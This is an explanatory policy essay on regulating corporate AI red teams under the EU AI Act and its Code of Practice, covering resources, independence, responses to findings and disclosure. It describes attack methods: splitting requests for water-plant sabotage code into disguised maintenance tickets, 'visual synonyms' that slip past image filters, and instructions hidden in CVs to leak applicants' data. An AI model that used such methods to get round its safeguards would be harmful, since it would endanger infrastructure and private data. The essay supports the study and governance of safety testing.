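# How regulation could make companies' AI red teams effective: funding, independence, binding findings and disclosure to regulators

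## What a corporate AI red team does and who decides what follows

A red team is a group of people, often aided by software, who attack an AI model or system to find harmful behaviour or weak safeguards. The model is the trained program, and the system is the product around it, including its interface, filters and connected tools. Companies that develop AI run red teams before a release, and sometimes after it, to find weaknesses before criminals do. The same companies usually set the team's budget, choose its manager, decide what to do about its findings and control who reads them. Regulation would have to solve the problem that a red team can do excellent work without the company changing anything in response.

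### From war games to language models

The "red" in "red team" comes from Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces how the practice spread from war games to computer security. In the 1980s the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, had independent evaluators play the attacker against classified systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" to probe their own defences. In a parallel tradition, red teams challenge ideas instead of networks. After the 1973 Yom Kippur War took Israel by surprise, Israeli intelligence set up a unit called Ipcha Mistabra ("the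 opposite side") to challenge its analysts' assumptions. Both traditions depend on the attackers having some independence from the people whose systems or plans they attack.

People disagree about what it means to "break" an AI model, so the goal is less clear than in a computer network intrusion, where the intruder either gets in or does not. CSET (2025), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, reported on a December 2024 workshop whose participants generally agreed that AI red teaming involves adversarial testing and that nobody had yet established best practices for it.

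### How a campaign runs

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the developer of ChatGPT organises the work. Staff begin by writing down what they do not yet know about the model, drawing up a threat model (a statement of who might harm whom, and how) and recruiting testers to match. For the language model GPT-4, the priorities included natural science, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour; for the image generator DALL-E 3, they were misinformation and bias. Staff understandably make these first choices themselves, because they know the early test results and the details of development.

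Next they choose which version the testers may attack. Testing a version without safeguards reveals the model's underlying capabilities, but the results may be out of date by the time the product is finished. If they wait until release, the testers can attack the model with its real safeguards in place, but the public already has access to it.

Testers then receive an interface, instructions and a format for reporting their findings. Some write prompts by hand and others have a second AI model generate them; the two methods combine well. A typical report includes the conversation that produced the bad output, the kind of harm, a risk rating and the tester's reasons for it. When the campaign ends, company staff compare the reports with the company's policies on model behaviour. If a policy covers the case, they judge whether the output violated it. If none does, they decide whether to write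 one or to change the behaviour they want from the model. Useful prompts become automated tests for later versions of the model.

Red teaming does find flaws. Testers of an early DALL-E found that they could get sexually explicit images past the safeguards with "visual synonyms", words for things that only look like the forbidden subject. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before release. Testers of GPT-4o, which can speak, found it answering in an imitation of the user's voice.

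### Benchmarks, audits and external evaluators

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, usually scored automatically, that allows comparison between models. Red teamers change their approach in response to what the model does, so they can look for its worst behaviour, which a fixed list may miss. But this makes their results harder to compare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the science, notes that the team's make-up, its instructions and the number of attack rounds can all alter the result.

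An audit is a review of whether an organisation or system conforms to standards, policies or procedures. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose demanding audits of the leading AI companies, in which outsiders with access to confidential information verify a company's safety claims and examine its practices. An auditor might check whether the red team had the access that the company's published policy promises, rather than trying to make the model misbehave as a red teamer would.

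An external evaluator is an organisation outside the company that tests its model, by red teaming or other means. External evaluators vary widely in how independent they are. *FLARE-AI* (2026) sets out a spectrum from in-house evaluation through contracted evaluation to evaluation by independent third parties. Outside experts whom a company recruits into its own campaign are closer to contracted evaluators than to independent third parties, because the company chooses them, decides what access they get and receives their results. For regulatory purposes, they are best treated as part of the company's red team.

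### One finding, from discovery to release

In a hypothetical case, a company plans to release a general-purpose model at the end of the month. Its red team has five people, three weeks and a fixed amount of computing time. The model refuses to write code that would shut down the pumps of a water-treatment plant. On the ninth day, a tester finds that it writes most of that code if she splits the request into pieces and disguises each as a routine maintenance ticket. She repeats the attack from scratch twenty times, and it works seven times. She records the conversations, rates the finding "high" and warns that she has tried only one disguise and suspects that others would work.

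The team asks for two more weeks and more computing time to try other disguises. The red team's manager reports to the head of engineering, who is responsible for the release date and grants two days. The summary for senior management lists the finding as "medium", on the grounds that an attacker would still need expert knowledge of the plant. Engineers add a filter that recognises maintenance tickets, and the tester's attack now fails in all twenty attempts. The risk owner, the executive responsible for the model's risks and for the decision to proceed, reads one page and approves the release on schedule. The company's public safety document lists "multi-step cyber requests" as a problem it has addressed, but omits the seven successes in twenty, the changed rating and the disguises that nobody tried.

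Nobody in this story lies, and each decision has a defence. The company nevertheless controlled the outcome at four points:

- Resources: the head of engineering decided how much searching the team could do. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), writing about attacks on AI companies' own defences, lists thin resources and limits on permitted attacks among the frequent weaknesses of red teaming.
- Reporting line: the finding reached the risk owner through a manager who depended on the person responsible for the launch. *From Battlefield to Boardroom* (2026) proposes a stricter arrangement, in which management may correct factual errors but may not soften or delete findings, and the red team presents them directly to a committee of the board.
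- Response: the risk owner could accept the remaining danger without explaining why. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes, no established mechanism exists for validating such decisions before a release.
- Disclosure: the company chose what outsiders would learn. It may have had good reasons, since, as CSET acknowledges, publishing the details of tests can expose proprietary data and create security risks.

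Each point has a corresponding legal duty. A duty of guaranteed resources would require the company to give its red team enough money, staff, time and computing power, either through a spending floor (a legal minimum set as a sum or a share) or through an adequacy standard (resources appropriate to the risk). A duty of independence would stop the people responsible for a product from controlling the red team that attacks it or rewriting the team's findings. A duty to respond would require the company to fix each finding or explain in writing why it has not. A duty of disclosure would require the company to share red-team results with an oversight body (a public authority entitled to receive safety information about AI models).

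*Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks* (Hicks, Guest and colleagues, 2023) reports a serious objection to building law around red teams. It summarises a workshop held to inform the British government, where the discussion concluded that red teaming is not a governance mechanism in itself and that any mandate should cover the whole of risk management. The objection is strong against a law that merely orders companies to "conduct red teaming", which a company could satisfy with a weekend exercise. It is weaker against duties that govern what happens before and after the exercise. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming becomes performative unless an organisation tracks and ranks its findings, fixes problems and checks the fixes. Even Ahmad and colleagues, writing from inside a company, conclude that the practice needs externally set thresholds and accountability for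 the risks it discovers.

### What a clean report can prove

Red teaming can show that a model has a flaw, but not that it has none. The tester's seven successes show that the model can produce the dangerous code, while the twenty failed attempts after the repair are much weaker evidence that it no longer can.

If an attack succeeds at a true rate *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A filter that still let the maintenance tickets through one time in seven would block twenty attempts in a row about one time in twenty. Those retries also test only one disguise, so they don't measure how well the filter blocks others.

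Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to standard safety tests. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the size of a widely used benchmark, its true failure rate could still be as high as one in 174 at 95 per cent confidence. A model that misbehaves once in a thousand prompts would pass that test without a single harmful answer 59 per cent of the time, and one that misbehaves once in ten thousand would do so 95 per cent of the time. Such tests are better at detecting common harms. If a model must answer 299 prompts without a failure, the chance of wrongly passing one that fails once in a hundred prompts is below five per cent. The tests are weak at detecting rare and catastrophic harms, which worry governments most.

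Skilled attackers can provide better evidence than a fixed list of prompts, but only if somebody knows how often they succeed. Suppose that a team's campaign would break nine out of ten unsafe models and only one out of ten acceptable ones. A single campaign that finds nothing then shifts the odds towards "acceptable" by a factor of nine. Without those two rates, nobody can tell how strong that evidence is. Estimating the first rate requires testing the team on a model known to have the dangerous capability, and Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports the result of such a check. Kaur also warns against counting an expert's hundred prompts as a hundred trials when each prompt is shaped by the last reply, because together they form a single trial.

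A law can therefore sensibly require a serious search, an honest record of what the team tried, and a response to what it found, but not a clean report, because that would reward companies for weak attacks. The value of a clean report also depends on the access and resources the company gives its red team. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that flaws escape detection more easily when a red team lacks either.

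### The EU AI Act in outline

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most of its obligations on the provider, the company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market. Two of its categories matter for red teams. A high-risk system is an AI system used for a purpose that the Act lists as dangerous to health, safety or rights, such as hiring or credit scoring. A general-purpose model with systemic risk is one of the most capable general models, and the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The company in the invented case would be the provider of such a model, and a firm that built a recruitment tool on it would be the provider of a high-risk system.

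In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary Code of Practice that providers of general-purpose models can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories write a safety and security report, called the Model Report, on each model with systemic risk, explaining why they consider the risks acceptable. Providers decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable, but they must set the criteria in advance (CSET, 2025). According to the European Commission, most of the relevant providers have signed. Providers that have not signed must still comply with the Act.

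The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Providers' obligations for these models began on 2 August 2025, but the Office could not use the Act's enforcement powers until 2 August 2026. During that year, it could hold technical discussions with companies. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists powers to request information and documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market.

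A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that other EU safety law already regulates, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In December 2026, the AI Office can therefore demand documents about the model in the invented case, but the high-risk rules do not yet bind the firm that sells the recruitment tool.

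## What the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice already require

EU law already contains part of each of the four duties. The rules for high-risk systems cover risk management and quality control in general, and they do not apply yet. For general-purpose models with systemic risk, one clause of the AI Act requires adversarial testing, and the Code of Practice supplies most of the detail. Adversarial testing means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, which is a red team's job. In the table, articles are binding provisions of the Act, recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before them, and measures and appendices belong to the Code.

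| Duty | High-risk systems: AI Act | General-purpose models with systemic risk: AI Act | General-purpose models with systemic risk: Code of Practice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed resources | Article 17: "resource management" as part of a quality system | Article 55: state-of-the-art evaluation, with nothing on budgets | Measure 8.2 and Appendix 3.4: appropriate money, staff, access, time and computing power | No spending floor |
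| Independence | Article 17: an accountability framework | Recital 114: internal or independent external testing | Measure 8.1: four risk responsibilities. Appendix 3.5: external evaluators, with two exceptions | No required independence for the internal red team as such; no test of independence in the qualification criteria for external evaluators |
| Duty to respond | Article 9: reduce risks until what remains is acceptable | Article 55: mitigate systemic risks. Article 93: measures at the Commission's request | Measure 4.2: proceed only if risks are acceptable. Measure 7.2: justify the decision | No duty to answer each finding |
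| Disclosure | Articles 9 and 17: keep documentation | Annex XI: describe adversarial testing. Articles 91 and 92: information and access on request | Measures 7.1 to 7.7: a Model Report by the time of release, or up to 15 business days later | No guarantee that the AI Office sees test results before release |

### Who has to comply, and from when

The AI Omnibus postponed high-risk rules, including Articles 9 and 17, to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which made compliance more burdensome than legislators had expected. A new European standard, EN 18286, has since set out how to build the quality system that Article 17 requires,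 according to BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026).

The obligations for general-purpose models already apply, but models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

Article 55(2), reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, lets providers rely on the Code only until a European standard replaces it. A provider that follows neither must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. The Code also states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Its safety rules are in a separate chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, independent experts whom the Commission appointed to lead the drafting. They wrote it assuming it would cover only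 about five to fifteen companies, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. That helps explain why the chapter can go into such detail about evaluation teams, and why its requirements won't necessarily suit every firm with a high-risk system.

### Resources: an adequacy standard without a figure

Article 17 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a quality management system, a documented set of policies and procedures for keeping the product within the law. The European Commission's *Article 17* text lists thirteen things the quality management system must include, and its most specific requirement on resources is "resource management, including security-of-supply related measures". A company could meet that requirement with a careful budgeting procedure that gave its red team very little. The article also scales these duties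 to the provider's size, but every provider must keep the degree of rigour needed for its systems to comply. A regulator could use that minimum against a company that underfunds its testers, but would have to base its case on the state of the product.

A financial institution that already follows EU rules on internal governance can use that compliance to meet most of Article 17, except the parts on risk management, monitoring after release and incident reporting. So if a bank develops its own credit-scoring system, financial regulation largely determines how it must manage resources and assign responsibility.

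The European Commission's *Article 9* text requires providers to test a high-risk system before it reaches the market, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined in advance. Providers must also evaluate the risks that may arise under "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which for a recruitment tool might include applicants who hide instructions to the AI in their CVs. A red team would be a natural way to study such misuse, but the article does not mention red teams or adversarial testing. A provider that ran only a fixed set of test cases could still plausibly claim to have met the testing requirement.

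The Code is far more specific. Measure 8.2 requires a company's management bodies to oversee the allocation of appropriate resources to those responsible for managing systemic risk, and names four kinds: people, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power. Appendix 3.4 covers the teams that evaluate models, which include red teams because Measure 3.2 lists red teaming as a method of model evaluation. The appendix applies to red teams whose work feeds into the full risk assessment that a company must complete before release, but not to the lighter checks that companies run at intervals during development.

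Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the danger they are studying. A doctorate, a widely used evaluation method or three years' relevant work would each be evidence of one or the other. The company must give them:

- adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal computations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards
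- information such as the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation), relevant training data and earlier results
- time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests, with "at least 20 business days" as an example that suits most systemic risks and methods
- enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs, together with adequate staff and engineering support.

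Engineering support matters because a software bug, or a refusal that a little more work would overcome, can make a dangerous model look harmless.

In the invented case, the red team had three weeks, or fifteen working days, and the head of engineering added two more days. That is three days short of the twenty in the Code's example. The company would not necessarily have broken its commitment, because the Code gives twenty days only as an illustration and requires whatever time is appropriate to the risk and the method. But it would have had to disclose the shortfall, because Measure 7.3 requires the Model Report to describe the access and other resources that internal evaluation teams received.

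Appendix 3.2 comes closer to a measure of effort. It requires evaluators to be at least as good at elicitation, the technical work of drawing out everything a model can do, as the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study. Appendix 3.3 adds that evaluations must test safeguards under attack, and must do so more thoroughly the more the company's case for release depends on them. The water-plant filter would do badly by this standard, because the company relied on it to approve the release, yet the team had tested it against only one disguise when a determined attacker could try dozens.

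The Code's glossary describes the non-state hackers that companies must secure their models against as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The Code gives no corresponding figures for the red team. To satisfy the resource provisions, a company therefore has to show that it provided enough for the risk, and a regulator that wants to enforce them has to show that the company did not.

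### Independence: clear for outsiders, vague for employees

The Act leaves companies almost entirely free to decide how they are organised. The European Commission states in its FAQ that the Act requires no particular internal governance, and it points providers of high-risk systems to the accountability framework in Article 17. This framework must set out the responsibilities of managers and other staff for every part of the quality system. On its face, a framework that put the same executive in charge of the launch and the red team would meet that requirement.

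Recital 114, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, mentions "internal or independent external testing" for general-purpose models, where "independent" applies only to the external testing. The recital also gives "accountability and governance processes" as an example of a risk-management policy, but recitals help courts interpret a law and do not create obligations of their own.

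Measure 8.1 of the Code requires companies to allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk. It also describes a pattern that companies can follow if they want the AI Office to presume that they comply:

- Oversight means supervising how the company manages risk, and in the Code's pattern it belongs to a committee of the board or another independent body.
- Ownership means managing the risks themselves. It belongs to executives who also run the activities that create those risks, such as the head of research or the head of product.
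- Support and monitoring means helping the risk owners and checking their work. It belongs to an executive such as a chief risk officer, who must not also be responsible for research or product development.
- Assurance means telling the board whether these arrangements are adequate, and it belongs to someone such as the head of internal audit.

The Code does not specify where a red team belongs, and its wording supports two answers. Ownership includes managing the "risk assessment and mitigation processes", so a head of product could claim the red team. In the recommended pattern, however, support and monitoring includes "conducting risk assessments", which would place the team under an executive with no product to launch. Under the second arrangement, the tester in the invented case would not have reported, through her manager, to the person responsible for the release date. Measure 8.1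 does not clearly rule out the first arrangement. A company may also depart from the recommended pattern if it defines the four responsibilities and allocates them suitably.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, covers all three measures on responsibility, resources and risk culture, but concentrates on Measure 8.1 because it most needs clarification. The report interprets the wording in light of the surrounding law and the measure's purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and offers companies priorities for each measure and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. It also applies two general principles of EU law. Proportionality limits what a rule can demand to what its aim requires, while *effet utile* favours readings that give the rule practical effect. *Effet utile* would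 support keeping the red team away from the product side, since a monitoring role achieves little if the people it monitors control its evidence. An interpretive report can strengthen that argument, but it cannot add an obligation to the Code.

Companies must describe how they allocate these responsibilities in their Safety and Security Framework, the document that explains how they manage systemic risk. The AI Office receives the unredacted framework within five business days of the framework's approval, so it can learn who holds each responsibility. However, the Code does not expressly require the company to name the red team's manager.

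Measure 8.3, on risk culture, comes nearest to protecting the independence of employees. Companies must take appropriate measures so that those responsible for managing risk take "a reasoned and balanced approach". The Code's example indicators of a healthy culture include sufficient independence and suitable incentives for staff who assess risk, and no retaliation against people who give the authorities information they reasonably believe to be true about systemic risks. Because these are only examples, a company could fail on one of them and still argue that its culture was healthy overall.

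The rules on external testing are firmer. Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test the model, in addition to testing by their own staff, with two exceptions. The first covers a model that is at least as safe as a reference model. The company must not foresee the new model causing harm in a materially different way, the new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's (apart from negligible differences), and no known feature of the new model may materially increase the risk. A model that has not gone through the Code's full assessment can still be the reference if it was placed on the market before the Code's publication, the company knows enough about it, and the company has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

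The second exception applies when a company looks for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. The company must start searching early, for instance through a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. It can then release the model without outside evaluation, although Measure 7.4 requires it to justify its use of either exception in the Model Report.

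To qualify, an external evaluator needs expertise in the risk and in evaluation, adequate information security, and an agreement to protect the commercial secrets it will see. These criteria don't include independence, though the Code's glossary defines an "independent external" evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and is free from its control in reaching conclusions. The definition leaves unclear how much paid work makes an evaluator financially dependent. An organisation that earns half its income from one developer would fail on most readings, but it is harder to judge one that earns a twentieth. When a company explains its choice of evaluator in the Model Report, it must refer to the qualification criteria, so it doesn't have to defend the evaluator's independence.

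### Findings: companies must answer for risks

Article 9 sets an order of preference for dealing with the risks of high-risk systems. Providers should eliminate or reduce a risk through design as far as is technically feasible, control what they cannot eliminate, and give the businesses that use the system the information and, where appropriate, the training they need. The remaining risk, from each hazard and from the system as a whole, must be "judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify who makes this judgment. In practice the provider decides first, and an authority might review the decision later.

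Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to conduct adversarial testing "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks", and separately to assess and mitigate those risks. Testing must therefore help reduce risks as well as report them, but the article does not specify how much mitigation is enough.

Measure 4.2 of the Code contains the strongest rule. A company may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon will not be, it must first take appropriate measures, including adding safeguards, reassessing the risks, and withholding, restricting or withdrawing the model as necessary. The rule could be weak because the company writes the criteria for acceptability, but Measure 4.1 limits its choice. For the gravest dangers, including attacks on critical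 infrastructure, the criteria must use measurable tiers based on what the model can do. The company must also leave a safety margin in case its evaluators failed to bring out the model's full abilities or attackers get around its safeguards.

That margin would have mattered in the water-plant case, where nobody had time to try other disguises. Under Measure 7.2, the company would have had to give the AI Office a detailed justification for treating the risk as acceptable, including details of the margin, how it reached its decision, and the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. The discovery of a second disguise would be an obvious example, and Measure 7.6 would then require the company to update its report.

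These provisions cover risks rather than a red team's individual findings. The company has to explain why the risk of cyberattacks aided by its model is acceptable, but it does not have to state whether it accepts the finding about the attack that succeeded seven times in twenty, has fixed the cause or disagrees with the tester. Measure 7.2 requires the report to cover whether and how external evaluators' views informed the decision to proceed, but has no such requirement for the internal red team. The company could also leave the change of rating from "high" to "medium" unexplained. However, Measure 10.1 requires companies to keep track of "key decisions" in risk assessment and show them to the AI Office on request, and a regulator could reasonably argue that downgrading a serious finding is one of them. Besides staff independence, Measure 8.3's examples of indicators of a healthy risk culture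 include staff using internal reporting channels and the company acting appropriately on their reports.

A large red-teaming campaign can produce thousands of overlapping findings, many of them trivial, so a rule about overall risk has the advantage of letting a company concentrate on the serious ones. But it also lets the company decide which findings are serious without recording reasons that the red team could challenge.

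### Disclosure: detailed reports, sometimes after release

Article 55 requires providers to document their adversarial testing. Annex XI lists the technical documentation they must keep and give to the AI Office on request. This includes, where applicable, a detailed description of the measures they took to conduct internal or external adversarial testing, such as red teaming. Articles 9 and 17 likewise require providers of high-risk systems to keep records, but do not require them to send test results to an authority routinely.

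Signatories of the Code commit to reporting without waiting for a request. Their Model Report must describe the model and how they intend it to behave (Measure 7.1), their reasons for proceeding (7.2), and any changes the model causes in the wider risk landscape, such as a new training technique that others could copy (7.5). Measure 7.3, which matters most for red teams, requires the company to supply all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, explain how it ran and scored the tests and how it drew out the model's abilities, and describe its safeguards and their limitations. Under Measure 7.4, the company must add any available reports from external evaluators, who keep control over the publication of their findings.

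The company must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can interpret the results for itself. Such samples reveal common failures much better than rare ones. If the company drew five at random from the tester's original twenty attempts, the chance of missing all seven successes would be about 8 per cent:

C(13,5) / C(20,5) = 1,287 / 15,504 ≈ 0.083

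If one output in a hundred were harmful, five samples would contain a harmful one about 5 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.049). The Code partly compensates for this by also requiring companies to provide any run that materially informs the understanding of a risk, and a larger random sample if the AI Office asks for one. But the company itself judges which runs are material, and the AI Office needs some reason to ask for a larger sample.

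The timing is a larger weakness. Measure 7.7 requires companies to give the AI Office the report by the time they place the model on the market, with no redactions except those that national security laws require. A company may deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report without delay. The interim report only has to give the reasons for proceeding and the changes in the risk landscape. For up to three weeks after release, the AI Office may therefore have the company's argument that the model is safe without the test results, samples or external evaluators' reports behind it. Even a report delivered on time can arrive on the day of release, and the Code does not require the company to wait for a reply.

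After that, companies must update the report when something materially undermines their justification, and at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. Smaller companies may provide less detail. The public receives only a summary, and only where one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. Companies report serious incidents separately, on tighter deadlines.

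Article 78, in the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* page, partly addresses companies' frequent objection that such material is too sensitive to share. Authorities must protect trade secrets, source code and public security, request only the data they strictly need, secure it and delete it when they no longer need it. They may still exchange information and issue warnings, and the Commission may share confidential material with foreign regulators under suitable confidentiality agreements. Because authorities must delete the data, the long-term record stays with the company, which under Measure 10.1 must keep its detailed description of the evaluations for at least ten years after release.

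### What the Commission can demand

The Commission can ask for more than a company chooses to put in its report. Under Article 91, it can request the documentation that a provider has drawn up under the Act, or any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The European Commission's *Article 91* text requires each request to state its purpose, specify the information and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission could probably use this power to obtain the tester's original report, with its "high" rating. But officials would need some idea that the report existed and was worth reading, and the Model Report might not give them any.

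*Article 92* of the Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself, either to assess compliance when the information it has gathered is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it. The Commission can appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code. Before requesting access, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards. This dialogue is the Office's most direct way under the Act to ask how a red team works, and it doesn't first have to show that the model is dangerous.

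Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary and appropriate. It can also request mitigation measures, but only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk". It can request measures to comply with the Act too, but the European Commission's *Article 93* text limits that power to the obligations in Articles 53 and 54, which deal mainly with documentation, copyright and the representatives that foreign providers must appoint. The text does not mention Article 55, which contains the duty to conduct adversarial testing. The Commission can still fine a provider for breaching Article 55, but a fine does not itself give a red team more time. On this wording, the Commission can more easily require a company to complete its records of red teaming than to improve the red teaming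 itself.

A company can also offer commitments during a dialogue under Article 93, and the Commission can make them binding if they consist of mitigation measures for a systemic risk. It is unclear whether a promise of more staff or a new reporting line for the red team would count. The Code's glossary supports a broad reading because it includes the allocation of responsibilities and resources among "systemic risk mitigations", but the Code is voluntary and cannot determine what the Act means.

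## Finding out where red teaming fails inside companies

Anyone drafting a rule needs to know which failure it should correct. More testing time will not help a red team whose findings nobody reads, and requiring a company to respond to findings achieves little if the team had no time to find anything. It helps to distinguish five kinds of failure, because they leave different evidence and call for different duties.

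| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Too little time or access | Testing starts days before release; testers see only the finished product with its filters on; the final report lists attacks that nobody tried |
| Too narrow a scope | Every campaign works through the same list of harms; nobody attacks the tools, accounts and databases connected to the model |
| Pressure on the team | The manager responsible for the launch also runs the red team; risk ratings fall between the tester's report and the executives' summary |
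| Findings not acted on | The same attack works on the next version; findings have no owner or deadline; testers never hear what happened |
| Results kept from outsiders | Published reports leave out success rates; external evaluators need the company's permission to publish |

The water-plant case shows signs of all five. Outsiders rarely see a real company this clearly, so they have to rely on surveys, interviews and the company's documents.

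### What the evidence can measure

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen AI companies signed voluntary commitments to the White House, which included internal and external red teaming. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on what it had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 decisions, and the whole group settled the rest. The average company satisfied 53 per cent of the indicators overall but only 35 per cent of those on red teaming. Seven of the sixteen had published adequate evidence of internal red teaming, and eight had done so for external red teaming. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that their red teaming covered every risk listed in the commitments.

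In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the risk-management organisation SaferAI scored the documents in which twelve companies describe how they manage catastrophic risks. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. A company that copied the best provision for each criterion from across the twelve documents would score 54 per cent.

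Both studies measure what companies disclose, but a company could run an excellent red team without publishing anything about it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, included a promise to publish anything. Their results also suggest that disclosure is an imperfect measure, because IBM scored zero on red teaming yet earned the point for reporting on its adversarial testing. Documents can also make a company's practices look better than they are. xAI's framework promised to share evaluation results, but the company released its model Grok 4 without the usual public report on it.

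So we can't conclude that nine of the sixteen companies had no internal red team. The objection is weaker against the study of frameworks, because companies make their promises in frameworks. Outsiders cannot hold a company to a promise it left out, however good its private practice. If documents don't reliably show what red teams do, regulators need a better source of evidence.

Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues looked more closely at daily practice in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*. For Data & Society, a research institute, and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, they interviewed 26 people involved in red teaming and observed three public events. They use pseudonyms for most of the people they quote. Such interviews can show how a failure happens, but not how common it is.

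The Future of Life Institute compared how eight companies let outsiders test a 2025 model before release, based partly on the companies' own survey answers.

All four pieces of evidence have aged. The interviews that Singh and colleagues quote date from 2023, before the EU adopted the AI Act. The institute's comparison describes conditions before the AI Office could enforce anything, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models than those it covers. California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the framework that Stelling and colleagues had scored. It dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally but published its reasons at length.

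### Time and access

According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI gave no external evaluator more than two to three weeks of continuous access to GPT-5 before releasing it, less than the 20 business days in the Code's example. The longest access Google DeepMind gave for Gemini 2.5 Pro was between three and five weeks, and xAI's for Grok 4 was more than five. These are maximums, so other evaluators of the same models may have had much less time. We can also infer little from them about the companies' own red teams, which may start earlier.

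OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai gave at least some evaluators a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Google DeepMind offered at most its normal model with the safety filters switched off, so refusals could still have hidden some of the model's abilities.

Cost also limits how often companies test. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that her team ran full red-teaming exercises only for major releases, because testing every small change would be expensive and slow down experiments. This is reasonable unless a small update changes what the model can do.

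Outsiders can seldom judge whether a company has budgeted enough. Wang and colleagues found only two companies, Google and Inflection, whose publications showed that they gave their trust and safety teams adequate resources or authority. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of computing power for safety research was unusual because it named a figure.

### Listed harms and isolated models

The instructions a company gives its testers largely determine what they find. At a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023, the organisers gave participants 21 categories of harm to look for. Such lists prevent gaps, but one practitioner interviewed by Singh and colleagues had noticed that testers rely on them even when free to look elsewhere. Open-ended instructions are better for discovering new harms but worse for covering known ones, so a serious campaign needs both kinds.

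Most companies' frameworks list two to four areas of risk, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Stelling and colleagues scored nine of the twelve companies at zero for commitments to look for risks outside the known categories, and the other three at no more than 10 per cent. Yet an earlier version of OpenAI's framework included a workstream for finding new categories of risk, so companies can make such a commitment.

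Majumdar and colleagues argue that most AI red teams attack a finished model and ignore the software, people and decisions around it. They propose "micro-level" red teaming of the model and "macro-level" red teaming of the whole system through seven stages, from the first idea to retirement. At the start, the red team would ask whether the problem needs AI and how the product might harm people. During design, it would look for ways the parts could fail together.

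For example, a recruitment tool's model might refuse every direct request for other applicants' details, but the tool could still leak them if an applicant hides instructions in a CV and the tool's database account can open every file. A red team that tested only the model would probably miss this.

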